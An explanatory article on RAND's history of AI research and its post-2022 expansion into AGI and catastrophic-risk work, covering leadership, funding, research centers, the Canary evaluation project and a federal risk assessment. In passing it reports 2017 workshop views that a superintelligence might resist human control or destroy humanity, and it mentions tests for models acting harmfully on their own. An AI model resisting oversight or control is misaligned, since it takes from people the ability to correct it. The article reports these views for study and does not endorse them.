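# RAND's turn toward artificial general intelligence and catastrophic AI risk after 2022

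## RAND and its work on AI before 2022

RAND is an American nonprofit that does public policy research, much of it for the federal government. It became known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, and its staff were writing artificial intelligence programs in the 1950s, when the field was new. After 2022 it built a line of research on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Before that, its researchers mostly treated AI as a tool that armed forces and agencies might adopt well or badly. They spent only a little time on the possibility of machines that nobody could control.

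### Sponsors, centers and review

The US Army Air Forces created Project RAND (short for "research and development") in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to hold on to the civilian scientists who had helped win the war. Its first assignment, according to RAND's *Our History*, was to design a "world-circling spaceship" (a satellite) in three weeks. The project left Douglas in 1948 and became an independent nonprofit.

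RAND does much of its work through federally funded research and development centers, which are private nonprofit bodies that the government pays to meet long-term needs it cannot meet as well elsewhere. RAND operates four of them. Project AIR FORCE, which grew out of the 1946 project, serves the Air Force, and the Arroyo Center serves the Army. The National Defense Research Institute serves the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense agencies. The fourth center serves the Department of Homeland Security. RAND also conducts studies for civilian agencies. A disclosure on file with the U.S. House of Representatives (2013) lists the departments of Education, Energy and Justice, the National Institutes of Health and NASA among its clients.

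Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in July 2022, told Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* that when these clients sponsor research, they own the question and RAND owns the results. RAND's researchers often tell a sponsor that the question is the wrong one, and Matheny estimated that they persuade the sponsor maybe a third of the time. Even so, an agenda built from sponsors' questions will tend to reflect sponsors' concerns, so it matters who paid for each study below.

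RAND has had written research standards since 1997 and last revised them in 2022. The 2022 version, *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, covers engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy, and reviewers apply it to both finished work and projects under way. RAND also requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest, and it names the funders of its published research. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), for example, had one external reviewer, the former Pentagon acquisition chief Frank Kendall, and three reviewers from inside RAND, two of whom had also advised or helped the team during the project. Such a review is probably better at catching weak methods than at catching assumptions that everyone at RAND shares.

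### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. RAND's recent papers treat AGI as plausible but its arrival date as unknown. A *global catastrophic risk* is the risk of events that seriously harm human civilization worldwide, whether or not anyone survives. An *existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

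*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its *weights* are the numbers that encode what it learned in training, so anyone who copies them has the model.

### The Logic Theorist, Delphi and "Alchemy"

In its early years RAND needed more computing power than it could buy, so its researchers built a room-sized computer, JOHNNIAC, in the basement of their Santa Monica headquarters. They programmed a computer to play chess, tried to simulate ground combat and wrote one of the first language-processing programs in an attempt to translate Russian. When the first scholarly book on AI appeared in 1963, six of its 20 chapters had already come out as RAND reports.

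The best known of these early efforts was the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of RAND developed it with Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Newell and Simon first described the program in *The Logic Theory Machine*, a RAND paper of June 1956. A computer can in principle find a proof by generating every valid chain of steps until one reaches the theorem, but the number of chains grows too fast for this to be practical. The Logic Theorist instead used heuristics, rules of thumb like those that people use. It started from the target theorem, looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would yield it, and treated whatever was still missing as a new, ideally easier problem.

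Shaw eventually got the program running on RAND's computer. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* recounts that, for one of these theorems, the program found a better proof than the known one. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) drew on work of this kind to try to explain how people think by specifying the processes a problem solver uses.

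The Air Force supported this research, and strategists soon began to include computers in their own thinking. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) describe the "doomsday machine" that Herman Kahn, then at RAND, imagined in the late 1950s, a device that would destroy all human life if its computer detected an unacceptable provocation. Kahn offered it as an example of how not to run nuclear strategy. His thought experiment linked computers to human extinction very early, but the danger in it came from the builders' instructions, which the computer followed exactly.

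RAND was meanwhile developing ways to forecast technology. Its staff had devised the Delphi method in the late 1940s to gather expert opinion without letting the most outspoken experts dominate. Participants answer separately and do not know who else is taking part. The researchers then summarize the reasons behind the extreme answers, send the summary to everyone and ask again. Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the method in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* to collect predictions on subjects from space travel to automation. Their panel expected that before the end of the century a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. The method gathers informed guesses, and reporting their median can make them look more certain than they are. RAND later published a critical analysis of the method.

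RAND also hired a skeptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. According to Brey (2001), he got the job through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, and was taken on as a consultant to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon. Dreyfus granted that their programs solved certain kinds of problems but thought they had given no insight into intelligence itself.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that AI had stalled in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition for the same reason. He held that digital programs could not have three abilities that people have: keeping a vague awareness of things at the edge of attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four kinds and concluded that only the two that do not require these abilities could be programmed, and that progress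 on the other two would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, one closer to the brain.

Newell and Simon criticized the paper vigorously. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which complained of "technical nonsense" in every paragraph and found Dreyfus's account of why machines could play checkers but not chess thoroughly muddled. Dreyfus's prediction has held up poorly. By 2024, as Wollowski (2024) noted in *Alchemy and AI*, neural networks were outperforming people at games, translation and pattern recognition, and they run on digital computers. Dreyfus still deserves some credit, since these systems learn from examples and rely little on the hand-written rules his paper attacked. The dispute was about whether machines could think, not whether they would be dangerous if they did.

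### Superintelligence at the nuclear workshops

Interest in AI revived in the 2010s with deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. At RAND, Osonde Osoba and William Welser examined bias and error in automated decisions in *An Intelligence in Our Image* (2017). Other RAND researchers studied AI and the military, and the question of superintelligence came up in a study of nuclear war.

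RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. The workshops had 16 participants in Santa Monica, 19 in San Francisco and 15 in Arlington, Virginia. Most participants were AI researchers or nuclear specialists.

Geist and Lohn's answer focused on mobile missile launchers. Deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. Russia and China rely heavily on missiles that move by road or rail, because an enemy must find them to destroy them. An AI that combined data from many sensors well enough to track the launchers would destroy that confidence. Hitting the launchers would still be hard because they keep moving. A RAND model suggested that even if the attacker knew a launcher's location when firing, and the missile took only ten minutes to arrive, it would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton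 ones to cover that launcher. One or two cruise missiles fired from close by could do the same.

But the system can be dangerous even if it does not work, because Russian planners who believe it works have a reason to fire early in a crisis or to build more missiles. Mistaken belief is also a danger in the paper's other main case, an AI that advises leaders on escalation. Such an AI can do harm without being connected to the launchers if a leader trusts it too much or an enemy has tampered with its training data.

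The workshops considered four futures for AI: progress might stall, continue in small steps, jump suddenly to a level still below humans in some respects, or end in superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than people. Geist and Lohn based the last future on the work of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that such a machine would either solve humanity's problems or destroy humanity, intentionally or incidentally. An AI that kept improving itself might reach superintelligence in hours or minutes.

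Participants fell into three rough camps. "Complacents" doubted that AI could manage the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance. They thought superintelligence was unlikely, and would probably be safer than humans if it did arrive. "Alarmists" thought superintelligence was eventually inevitable and likely to destroy humanity. "Subversionists" worried mostly about enemies tricking the AI, and they expected a superintelligence to resist both trickery and human control. Participants were therefore already discussing loss of control and extinction in 2017, five years before RAND's leadership changed.

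Geist and Lohn then set superintelligence aside, arguing that nuclear policy would make no difference once it existed. A benevolent superintelligence would save humanity from nuclear war, and a malevolent one would have many ways to kill everyone besides nuclear strikes. They added that most AI experts did not see superintelligence as imminent or inevitable, though supporters of the idea thought the stakes justified attention even at low odds. The subject takes up a few paragraphs in 22 pages. In a companion article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (2018), Lohn and Geist called the AI of the day "a far cry" from computers that turn against their creators.

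This is a good argument for a paper about nuclear war, but it doesn't show that the risk is small or settle what anyone should do about it.

The workshops do not show how likely any of these futures was. Geist and Lohn reported no vote counts, and they suspected that their participants cared more about AI safety than most people in their fields, so the Complacents may have been underrepresented. If anything, this makes it more telling that the group still produced a paper about missiles and advisers.

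In San Francisco, several AI researchers suggested that hardware might become the bottleneck in AI. Because few factories make graphics processors, they thought governments might be able to build some kind of control regime around them. Many others in the room were skeptical, but the exchange anticipated a later debate. In Arlington, most participants doubted that arms control for AI was feasible or desirable, and some thought it would require measures as extreme as interning AI researchers.

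RAND paid for the project with gifts from supporters and its own operating income. The Pentagon had not asked for it.

### What the Pentagon asked

Congress had ordered the Defense Department to study AI. In December 2018 the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office charged with spreading AI through the department, asked RAND for an independent assessment, which became the 2019 posture report. Tarraf and colleagues examined how well placed the department was to build or buy AI, test it and keep it running on a large scale. They held 68 interviews in government and 34 in industry and universities, wrote six historical case studies, and analyzed the department's AI spending in an annex that is not public.

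RAND concluded that the Department of Defense was badly placed for AI. The department had an ambitious AI strategy but no baselines or metrics for judging progress, and it had given the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center a mandate without the authority or resources to carry it out. Data was often missing or unusable, and the department had no clear way to grow or keep track of its AI talent. C4ISRNET (2019) reported these blunt findings under the headline *The Pentagon lacks a coherent vision for AI*.

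In the report, Tarraf and colleagues also sorted military AI by how well its setting tolerates mistakes. Office systems, such as software for personnel or health records, run in a controlled setting where mistakes are recoverable. They thought that investment begun in 2019 could put these systems into wide use within about five years. They expected most systems that support missions from a distance, such as software that helps analysts review drone video, to take five to ten years. Most battlefield systems would take longer because the algorithms were fragile and an enemy would try to break them.

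Tarraf and colleagues judged that methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring that it would perform safely, and they wanted every funded AI project to budget for testing. Their safety concern was unreliable equipment. They took from the legislation the premise that the department should be scaling AI up, and their sponsor had kept ethical principles out of the study because another advisory board was already drafting some. Given that scope, they had little occasion to ask whether some systems should not be built at all.

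In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) examined practical uses of AI on the battlefield. In two experiments, they adapted the rules of a commercial tabletop wargame to show how two types of vehicle would perform in company-sized battles: remotely operated or fully autonomous combat vehicles, and vehicles that used AI to keep track of their surroundings.

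*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* came closest of all this work to the later worry about control. Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues (2020) asked what happens to deterrence in a conventional crisis when machines make some of the decisions. They ran a wargame in which each side had autonomous weapons and could choose how much freedom to give them. Players changed the level of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines then led to escalation that no player had intended. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at reading an opponent's signals, especially signals that the opponent wants to back down.

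Wong and colleagues called their study exploratory, and this was a single game, so it shows that such escalation can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would. It also differs from loss of control as defined above. The players lost control of the crisis while the weapons worked as designed, and nothing in the published findings suggests a machine that resisted correction or pursued its own aims. Accordingly, the study's proposed remedies were familiar ones for a defense research institute: planners should check new weapons and operating concepts for their potential to escalate a conflict before anyone fielded them, and should play more wargames.

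## The leaders, money and centers behind the change

RAND (2022) announced on June 7 that its trustees had chosen Jason Matheny as its sixth president, after a search committee considered nearly 200 people. He took over on July 5 from Michael Rich, who had led RAND since 2011. Michael Leiter, the chair of the trustees, praised Matheny's vision and his long habit of reading RAND's research, and Matheny talked about new challenges in a new century. Neither mentioned AI, but within two years RAND had a research center for frontier AI policy, another for AI security and biosecurity, and millions of dollars in gifts from a funder worried about advanced AI.

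### Matheny's career before RAND

Matheny came to AI through infectious disease. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from his first weeks in the job, he went to college in Chicago hoping to design affordable housing. In the library he came across a World Bank report estimating that vaccine-preventable diseases killed about 2.5 million people a year, most of them children, and he turned to public health. Several years later he was working on an HIV prevention program in India when he heard that a laboratory had built the polio virus from scratch. His colleagues had worked for decades to eradicate smallpox, and it now seemed only a matter of time before somebody could rebuild the smallpox virus in a basement.

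Matheny started reading about biotechnology and risk and kept seeing the name of Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who by then directed the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-range strategic comparisons. Matheny emailed him, unsure whether he had the right address, and Marshall invited him to visit. This was Matheny's introduction to national security. His early employers included the Center for Biosecurity, Oxford University and the World Bank, and he co-founded two biotechnology companies, according to *Dr. Jason Matheny*, a biography from the Washington think tank CNAS. RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023) lists a bachelor's degree in art history, master's degrees in public health and business, and a doctorate in applied economics.

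Matheny then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for the US intelligence agencies, to work on better ways to detect biological weapons. He later directed its Office of Anticipating Surprise, where he oversaw an experiment in which tens of thousands of ordinary people predicted world events and researchers combined their answers. RAND's Delphi panels had also pooled judgments, but from far fewer people, all of them experts. Matheny became IARPA's director in 2015 and later an assistant director of national intelligence.

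Matheny's next jobs brought him closer to AI policy. In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and he became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In an interview posted on CSET's website, he called for AI war games and discussed two of the commission's recommendations, which were to appoint a senior official to handle AI in national security and to form a working group with allies to make their AI systems work together. These proposals concern competition and coordination, and they give no sign that Matheny also thought about human extinction.

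He joined the Biden White House in 2021 to lead its policy on technology and national security. ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, lists three White House posts he held: deputy assistant to the president, deputy director for national security in the science office, and the National Security Council's coordinator for technology.

At RAND he talked openly about catastrophe. In the August 2022 profile he listed his priorities as making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's name for the shrinking role of facts in public life. As an example of a technology without good defenses, he said someone could synthesize a new virus for $100,000, while developing a vaccine cost more than $1 billion, which gave the attacker a cost advantage of 10,000 to 1. The comparison is a bit loose, since a synthesized virus is not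 yet an epidemic and one vaccine can protect against every copy of it. The profile mentioned AI only as part of his earlier career.

Matheny also said he hoped history would remember him for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater", and added, "Hopefully greater." A reduction of .00000001 percent, or one in ten billion, would save less than one life in expectation among the roughly eight billion people now alive. So the hope makes most sense for someone who also counts the people who would never be born if humanity died out.

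### Alstott, Mitre and Nevo

Jeff Alstott, who built RAND's first center for frontier AI policy, had worked in the same offices as Matheny. According to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, he managed IARPA programs on subjects including AI, biosecurity and forecasting, and then held posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office. He has a Cambridge doctorate on complex networks.

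In ChinaTalk's *RAND's Jeff Alstott on Facts and Policymaking*, Alstott told Jordan Schneider that he had come to RAND to build an "ecosystem" of research on frontier AI and national security that would continue if he were hit by a bus. This became the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), whose mission he described as "beat China and don't die." The center's work pursues both aims, which can conflict because a country hurrying to stay ahead of a rival has less time to make its systems safe. Nearly three years after arriving, Alstott decided the center could run without him and said he would step down as director within a few months.

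Jim Mitre came from defense planning. When RAND promoted him in January, it said he had spent more than a decade in senior Pentagon jobs (RAND, 2026). He was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy and later advised the deputy secretary of defense on data and AI. At RAND, he ran a program on international security and defense policy, and then the Global and Emerging Risks division (GER), which does most of the work on catastrophic AI risk. He and Joel Predd also launched RAND's public writing on the geopolitics of AGI.

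Before joining RAND, Sella Nevo led a group at Google Research that used machine learning to forecast floods. He also co-founded a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, according to his edX instructor biography. He sits on the advisory board of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster. At RAND he directed the Meselson Center, which worked on biosecurity and on protecting AI systems from theft and attack. His best-known work there was on the security of model weights.

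Matheny told Schneider in 2023 that RAND's interview panels also ask candidates for some long-term roles how they think about compassion toward future generations. He thought his AI and biosecurity staff felt an urgency like that of RAND's early nuclear strategists, some of whom had turned down a pension because they expected to die in a nuclear war before they could collect it. Panels that ask this question will tend to pick people who already take distant catastrophes seriously. This is sensible if the job is to study catastrophes, but it also makes RAND's staff less likely to say the risk is exaggerated.

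### From TASP and Meselson to CAST

RAND has since merged GER's first two centers, TASP and the Meselson Center, into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, a 2026 RAND job notice, puts CAST's full-time staff at about 75, less than three years after the original two centers began. Alstott had put TASP alone at between 50 and 100 people, "depending on how you count". The figures probably differ because many people at these centers work part-time or on fellowships, so comparing them can't show whether CAST is bigger than the two centers it replaced.

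According to RAND, CAST studies runaway AI as well as compute (the chips and processing time that AI needs), AI's demand for electricity, the security of AI systems, the misuse of AI in biology and how societies could withstand an outbreak. One group studies "mirror life", a possible form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms, which might endanger people, animals and plants. Another is trying to build AI analysts that would do CAST's research.

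RAND set up training programs alongside the centers. By the summer of 2023 it was taking applications for a Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. Fellows choose how to spend about 80 percent of their time and spend the rest on analysis for policymakers. RAND has also hired "research residents" on fixed terms. It advertised one residency, running the biological side of its AI evaluation team, at between $141,800 and $267,100. Alstott pointed out that young researchers could get a security clearance at RAND, which would help them if they later moved to the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. RAND's long history as a defense contractor also let TASP check its analyses against classified information, which few other think tanks can do.

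RAND's work on AGI took longer to get a center. In September 2025 the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative was still part of TASP. The initiative and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned the paper collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). RAND still called it an initiative on February 19, 2026, when it published Mitre and Predd's webinar *The Geopolitics of AGI* (2026), but by March 12 RAND listed it as a center within GER. Predd directs the center.

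Mitre and Predd explained in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* why RAND had taken up the subject. A decade earlier, they wrote, few people had believed AGI would come in their lifetime, but now officials and executives had to face the possibility that AI would soon match or exceed people at nearly everything that matters to an economy or an army. They acknowledged that nobody may be able to tell when a company crosses the threshold, so their case for the research rests on AI continuing to advance, whether or not people agree on when it becomes AGI. The center also runs games on AI crises and has held hundreds of them, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

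Matheny is still RAND's president. Mitre became its chief research officer on January 12, 2026, in charge of research priorities and standards across RAND's work in the United States. RAND (2026) named Matan Chorev as Mitre's successor at GER on March 12. Chorev had been deputy head of the division, and before that principal deputy director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. RAND's *Leadership* confirms all three posts.

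Steph Guerra seems to have replaced Nevo as director of CAST, the center that had absorbed TASP. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview from July 23, still identifies Nevo as director, as does an undated RAND list of GER's center directors. RAND's *Staff*, which appears to be newer, lists Guerra. She is a biologist with a Harvard doctorate whose work at the White House science office and the Department of Veterans Affairs included biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. She came to RAND as a senior research resident, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Stephanie Guerra*.

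### Canary

Canary is a joint project of RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. The project develops structured tests that should reveal a new model's dangerous abilities before they cause harm. RAND's *Canary* describes two kinds of danger, people misusing a model and a model acting harmfully on its own. Matheny called it RAND's first project to assess frontier systems while they were still in development. Canary has since tested how far AI could help someone make a pathogen.

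The main funder is the Audacious Project, an initiative at the conference organization TED that raises large sums from groups of donors. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) cites the concern that malicious people could use AI to strengthen attacks, including cyberattacks. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put the total funding at about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR. The remaining $21 million or so was presumably for RAND's side of the work. RAND adds some of its own discretionary research money.

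It was METR's first funding on an institutional scale. METR runs on donations, so it doesn't have to bill the companies whose products it tests. AI companies do give it free access to their models, and it has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR still isn't fully independent of AI companies, because it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

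### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is a large funder of AI safety work, and according to Schneider it gave Matheny a lot of latitude in the early years of CSET. It made at least five gifts to RAND for him to spend at his discretion. The table also includes its grant for Canary, which had a set purpose.

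| Date | Funder | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $5.5 million | A technology policy training program; a research fund on emerging technology and security |
| After April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $10.5 million | The training program and research fund; RAND's graduate school; a new center for China studies |
| After April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $2.5 million | The training program and research fund |
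| After July 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $6 million | TASP |
| No date given | Open Philanthropy | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2024 | The Audacious Project | About $38 million, including about $17 million for METR | Canary |

The five Open Philanthropy gifts total $38.5 million. Open Philanthropy classified $24.5 million of this as work on potential risks from advanced AI and the rest as biosecurity. The AI portion included a $10.5 million gift, some of which Matheny put into the graduate school and the China center. RAND has not broken that gift down by use, so the amount that went to research on AI catastrophe could be well below $24.5 million.

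This funding is not a large part of RAND's budget. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists fiscal 2025 revenue of $469.7 million, after subtracting subcontracts and RAND-initiated research. Federal agencies supplied about $334 million, or 71 percent. Contributions of $59.2 million and foundation money of $32.2 million made up another 19 percent. The five Open Philanthropy gifts, which arrived over more than a year, together equal about 8 percent of fiscal 2025 revenue.

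For a center of 75 people, however, the five gifts are a lot of money. If the average CAST salary is in the middle of the range RAND advertised for its research resident, which is only a guess, salaries would total about $15 million a year before overhead, and the gifts would cover them for about two and a half years. This is probably the more useful comparison, because RAND can't simply move money from an Army contract to a study of human extinction.

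Other donors have also contributed. RAND's list of GER's philanthropic supporters includes Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures (the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation), Longview, Founders Pledge, Effektiv Spenden and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much work on AI risk. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to preventing global catastrophes. The list also includes donors with other interests, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. Critics have alleged that donors with a stake in AI safety shaped RAND's policy advice.

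RAND names the donors who gave at least $100,000 in fiscal 2025 and lists unrestricted and directed gifts separately, but it does not give the size of each gift. The unrestricted list includes money given on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, and the directed list includes Tallinn. The $59.2 million in contributions covers every subject RAND studies, from veterans to schools, so it can't show how much donors gave for AI.

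### What the money allowed

Commissioned research starts from the sponsor's question, which suits an agency with a decision to make but works badly for dangers that fall outside every agency's remit or that nobody in government has thought to ask about yet. RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. Much of CAST's research starts with philanthropic money, as does the AGI center's.

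Alstott said TASP tries to guess what officials will ask in six months or six years and does the work in advance. He gave electricity as an example. The United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's frontier AI computing power, by his figure, and he saw that the grid might not be able to supply many more chips. So he brought together energy researchers and people who understood AI computing, and asked them for a table of every step the executive branch could take on its own, ranked by how many gigawatts each would add.

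The team took about a year to make the table. Officials had been worried about shortages of gas turbines, but the team found that other steps would add far more power, especially loosening rules so that owners could upgrade existing plants and make better use of them. TASP could then brief officials who were already looking for answers. The study belongs to the "beat China" half of Alstott's motto, and it shows that working ahead of demand is useful beyond research on catastrophe.

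Matheny told Schneider that RAND had at least as much unconstrained money in 2023 as CSET or the early RAND had had, though it was a smaller share of the budget. He credited foundations and the more ambitious projects of government sponsors like the Office of Net Assessment. Before Matheny arrived, gifts had helped pay for Geist and Lohn's paper on AI and nuclear war.

The gifts under Matheny were larger and let him choose what to study. When an agency pays for a study, it wants the answer, which gives some assurance that the question matters to somebody outside RAND. With discretionary gifts, the president has to judge that himself. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. That may well be true, but donors may still influence the agenda, because they decide whether a line of research can exist and can stop giving if they dislike how a president uses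 the money.

### Matheny, ChatGPT and the timing

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than five months after Matheny started. Interest in AI then rose almost everywhere, so it is hard to tell how much of the change at RAND was his doing.

The August 2022 profile is the best evidence that Matheny mattered, because it shows him talking about technological disaster and extinction before ChatGPT came out. The gifts also suggest that he mattered personally. In explaining the April 2023 gift, Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. It also thought RAND was well placed to use the money, but it let him decide how to spend it. A president without that record would probably have had a harder time getting the money on those terms. The first head of TASP came from the same part of government as Matheny.

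Even under another president, RAND would very likely have done much more work on AI after 2022. Many organizations without Matheny took up AI in the same years. Alstott recalled that nobody on congressional staffs knew anything about frontier AI at first, but that later everybody had an opinion. Other think tanks moved into TASP's subjects so often that TASP repeatedly dropped a topic and looked for another.

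The trustees may also deserve some of the credit. After asking staff, clients, grantmakers and donors what kind of leader RAND needed, they picked a man whose career had covered biological weapons and AI. Leiter did not give AI as a reason for the choice, but the trustees probably had that record in mind.

ChatGPT is probably a large part of why RAND does so much AI research, while Matheny probably had more influence on the choice of topics. In 2022 he was mainly worried about engineered viruses, and RAND's new centers studied pathogens alongside AI from the start, which would be unusual if RAND were only responding to a popular chatbot. It is less clear that he set out to have RAND study AGI in particular. The AGI initiative got its own center only in 2026, after more than three years of enormous improvement in AI, and by then a RAND president with no special interest in extinction risk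 might have approved it too.

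## Expert judgement on AI among other global catastrophes

RAND had no agreed view of extinction, despite Matheny's interest in it. In 2024 it published two expert judgments on the dangers of AI: a panel discussion among five of its researchers, and an assessment for the federal government that compared AI with five other hazards, including nuclear war and supervolcanoes.

### Five researchers on one panel

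RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a newsletter summary of the March 12 panel, lists the danger that most worried each researcher. Jeff Alstott, the founder of TASP, feared "the resurrection of smallpox." He said that making a biological weapon no longer takes much special equipment, but that attackers have been held back because they lack the knowledge, which AI could supply.

Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the ethics of new technology, compared AI to climate change. He expected a series of small harms that could gradually weaken people's institutions and their power to run their own lives, rather than a sudden event. Jonathan Welburn's worst case was an economy in which the owners of capital hold all the new technology and wealth and make all the decisions, though he thought humanity would eventually get through the shock. Edward Geist, co-author of the 2018 paper on AI and nuclear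 war, called AI "an amplifier for human stupidity." He meant that machines could do what people ask for when they should have asked for something else, and could make human mistakes faster and in larger numbers. Nidhi Kalra worried more about climate change, nuclear war and income inequality than about AI, which she feared would make it even harder for people to tell fact from fiction.

According to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Boudreaux and Alstott thought AI threatened humanity's future. Welburn and Kalra did not expect irreversible harm, and Kalra cited people's resilience.

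This disagreement is partly about what "existential" means. The slow decline Boudreaux describes might leave everyone alive, so it counts only if the term covers more than extinction. A smallpox attack might not count if enough people survived. In RAND's summary, nobody's main worry was an AI that seizes power on its own.

Doubters had a public platform at RAND, even though its hiring may favor people who worry about catastrophe. Five people at one event are too few to show how common each view was among RAND's staff. Three of the five (Kalra, Geist and Boudreaux) also worked on the government assessment, and Kalra handled the chapter on AI with Emily Lathrop.

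### What Congress asked for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the assessment. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored the bill, which died as a separate measure, according to LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Congress instead passed it in December 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization act. The original version would have made the President responsible for the assessment, with help from an interagency committee. The final version gave the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

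The law, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, treats a risk as existential only if it could wipe out humanity, a narrower definition than many philosophers use. It required a report within a year and then every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also cover the most worrying individual threats, with estimates for each "where reasonably feasible and credible," and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. Homeland Security must also add a strategy to federal emergency plans for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe.

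Congress named pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from "emerging technologies" as examples of global catastrophic risks, but did not name AI. The assessment took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

The government paid for this study, which Homeland Security and FEMA gave to the federally funded center that RAND runs for the department. The team, led by Henry Willis and Anu Narayanan, thanked Matheny for advice and Alstott and Sella Nevo for introductions to other scholars. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the result on October 31, about ten months after the law's first deadline.

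### Six hazards compared

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed unclassified research and asked the same questions about each hazard: what could cause it, what it would do, how strong the evidence is, and what people could do about it. They sorted consequences into four categories:

- **Mortality:** deaths within a few years, in bands from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".
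- **Ecosystem instability:** damage to the natural systems that people depend on.
- **Societal instability:** disruption of economies and governments.
- **Reduced human capability:** loss of health, social ties or control over one's surroundings.

For the last three categories they also considered how intense the harm would be, how far it would spread and how long it would last. They thought a death count was not enough, because an event that killed relatively few people could still bring down governments. This broad definition covers both Boudreaux's slow catastrophe and Alstott's sudden one.

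They rated uncertainty separately, as high, medium or low confidence in their understanding of how an event might lead to catastrophe, collapse or extinction, and whether humanity would recover. They had high confidence that extinction is permanent, medium confidence in their understanding of how people recover from catastrophes, and low confidence about most other steps. Low confidence means that new research could easily change the answer, not that the probability is low.

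| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Increasing, but by an unclear amount |
| Asteroids and comets | About 3,000 meters across: once in 10 million years | Geologic record and observations of space | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 percent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
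| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; over 4°C, less than 1 percent | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on tipping points | Increasing |
| Pandemics | Human behavior raises it | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear but incomplete geologic record | Constant |

Over the 30 years that Congress asked about, these rates work out to about a 0.2 percent chance of a supereruption and a 3-in-a-million chance of a 3,000-meter impact.

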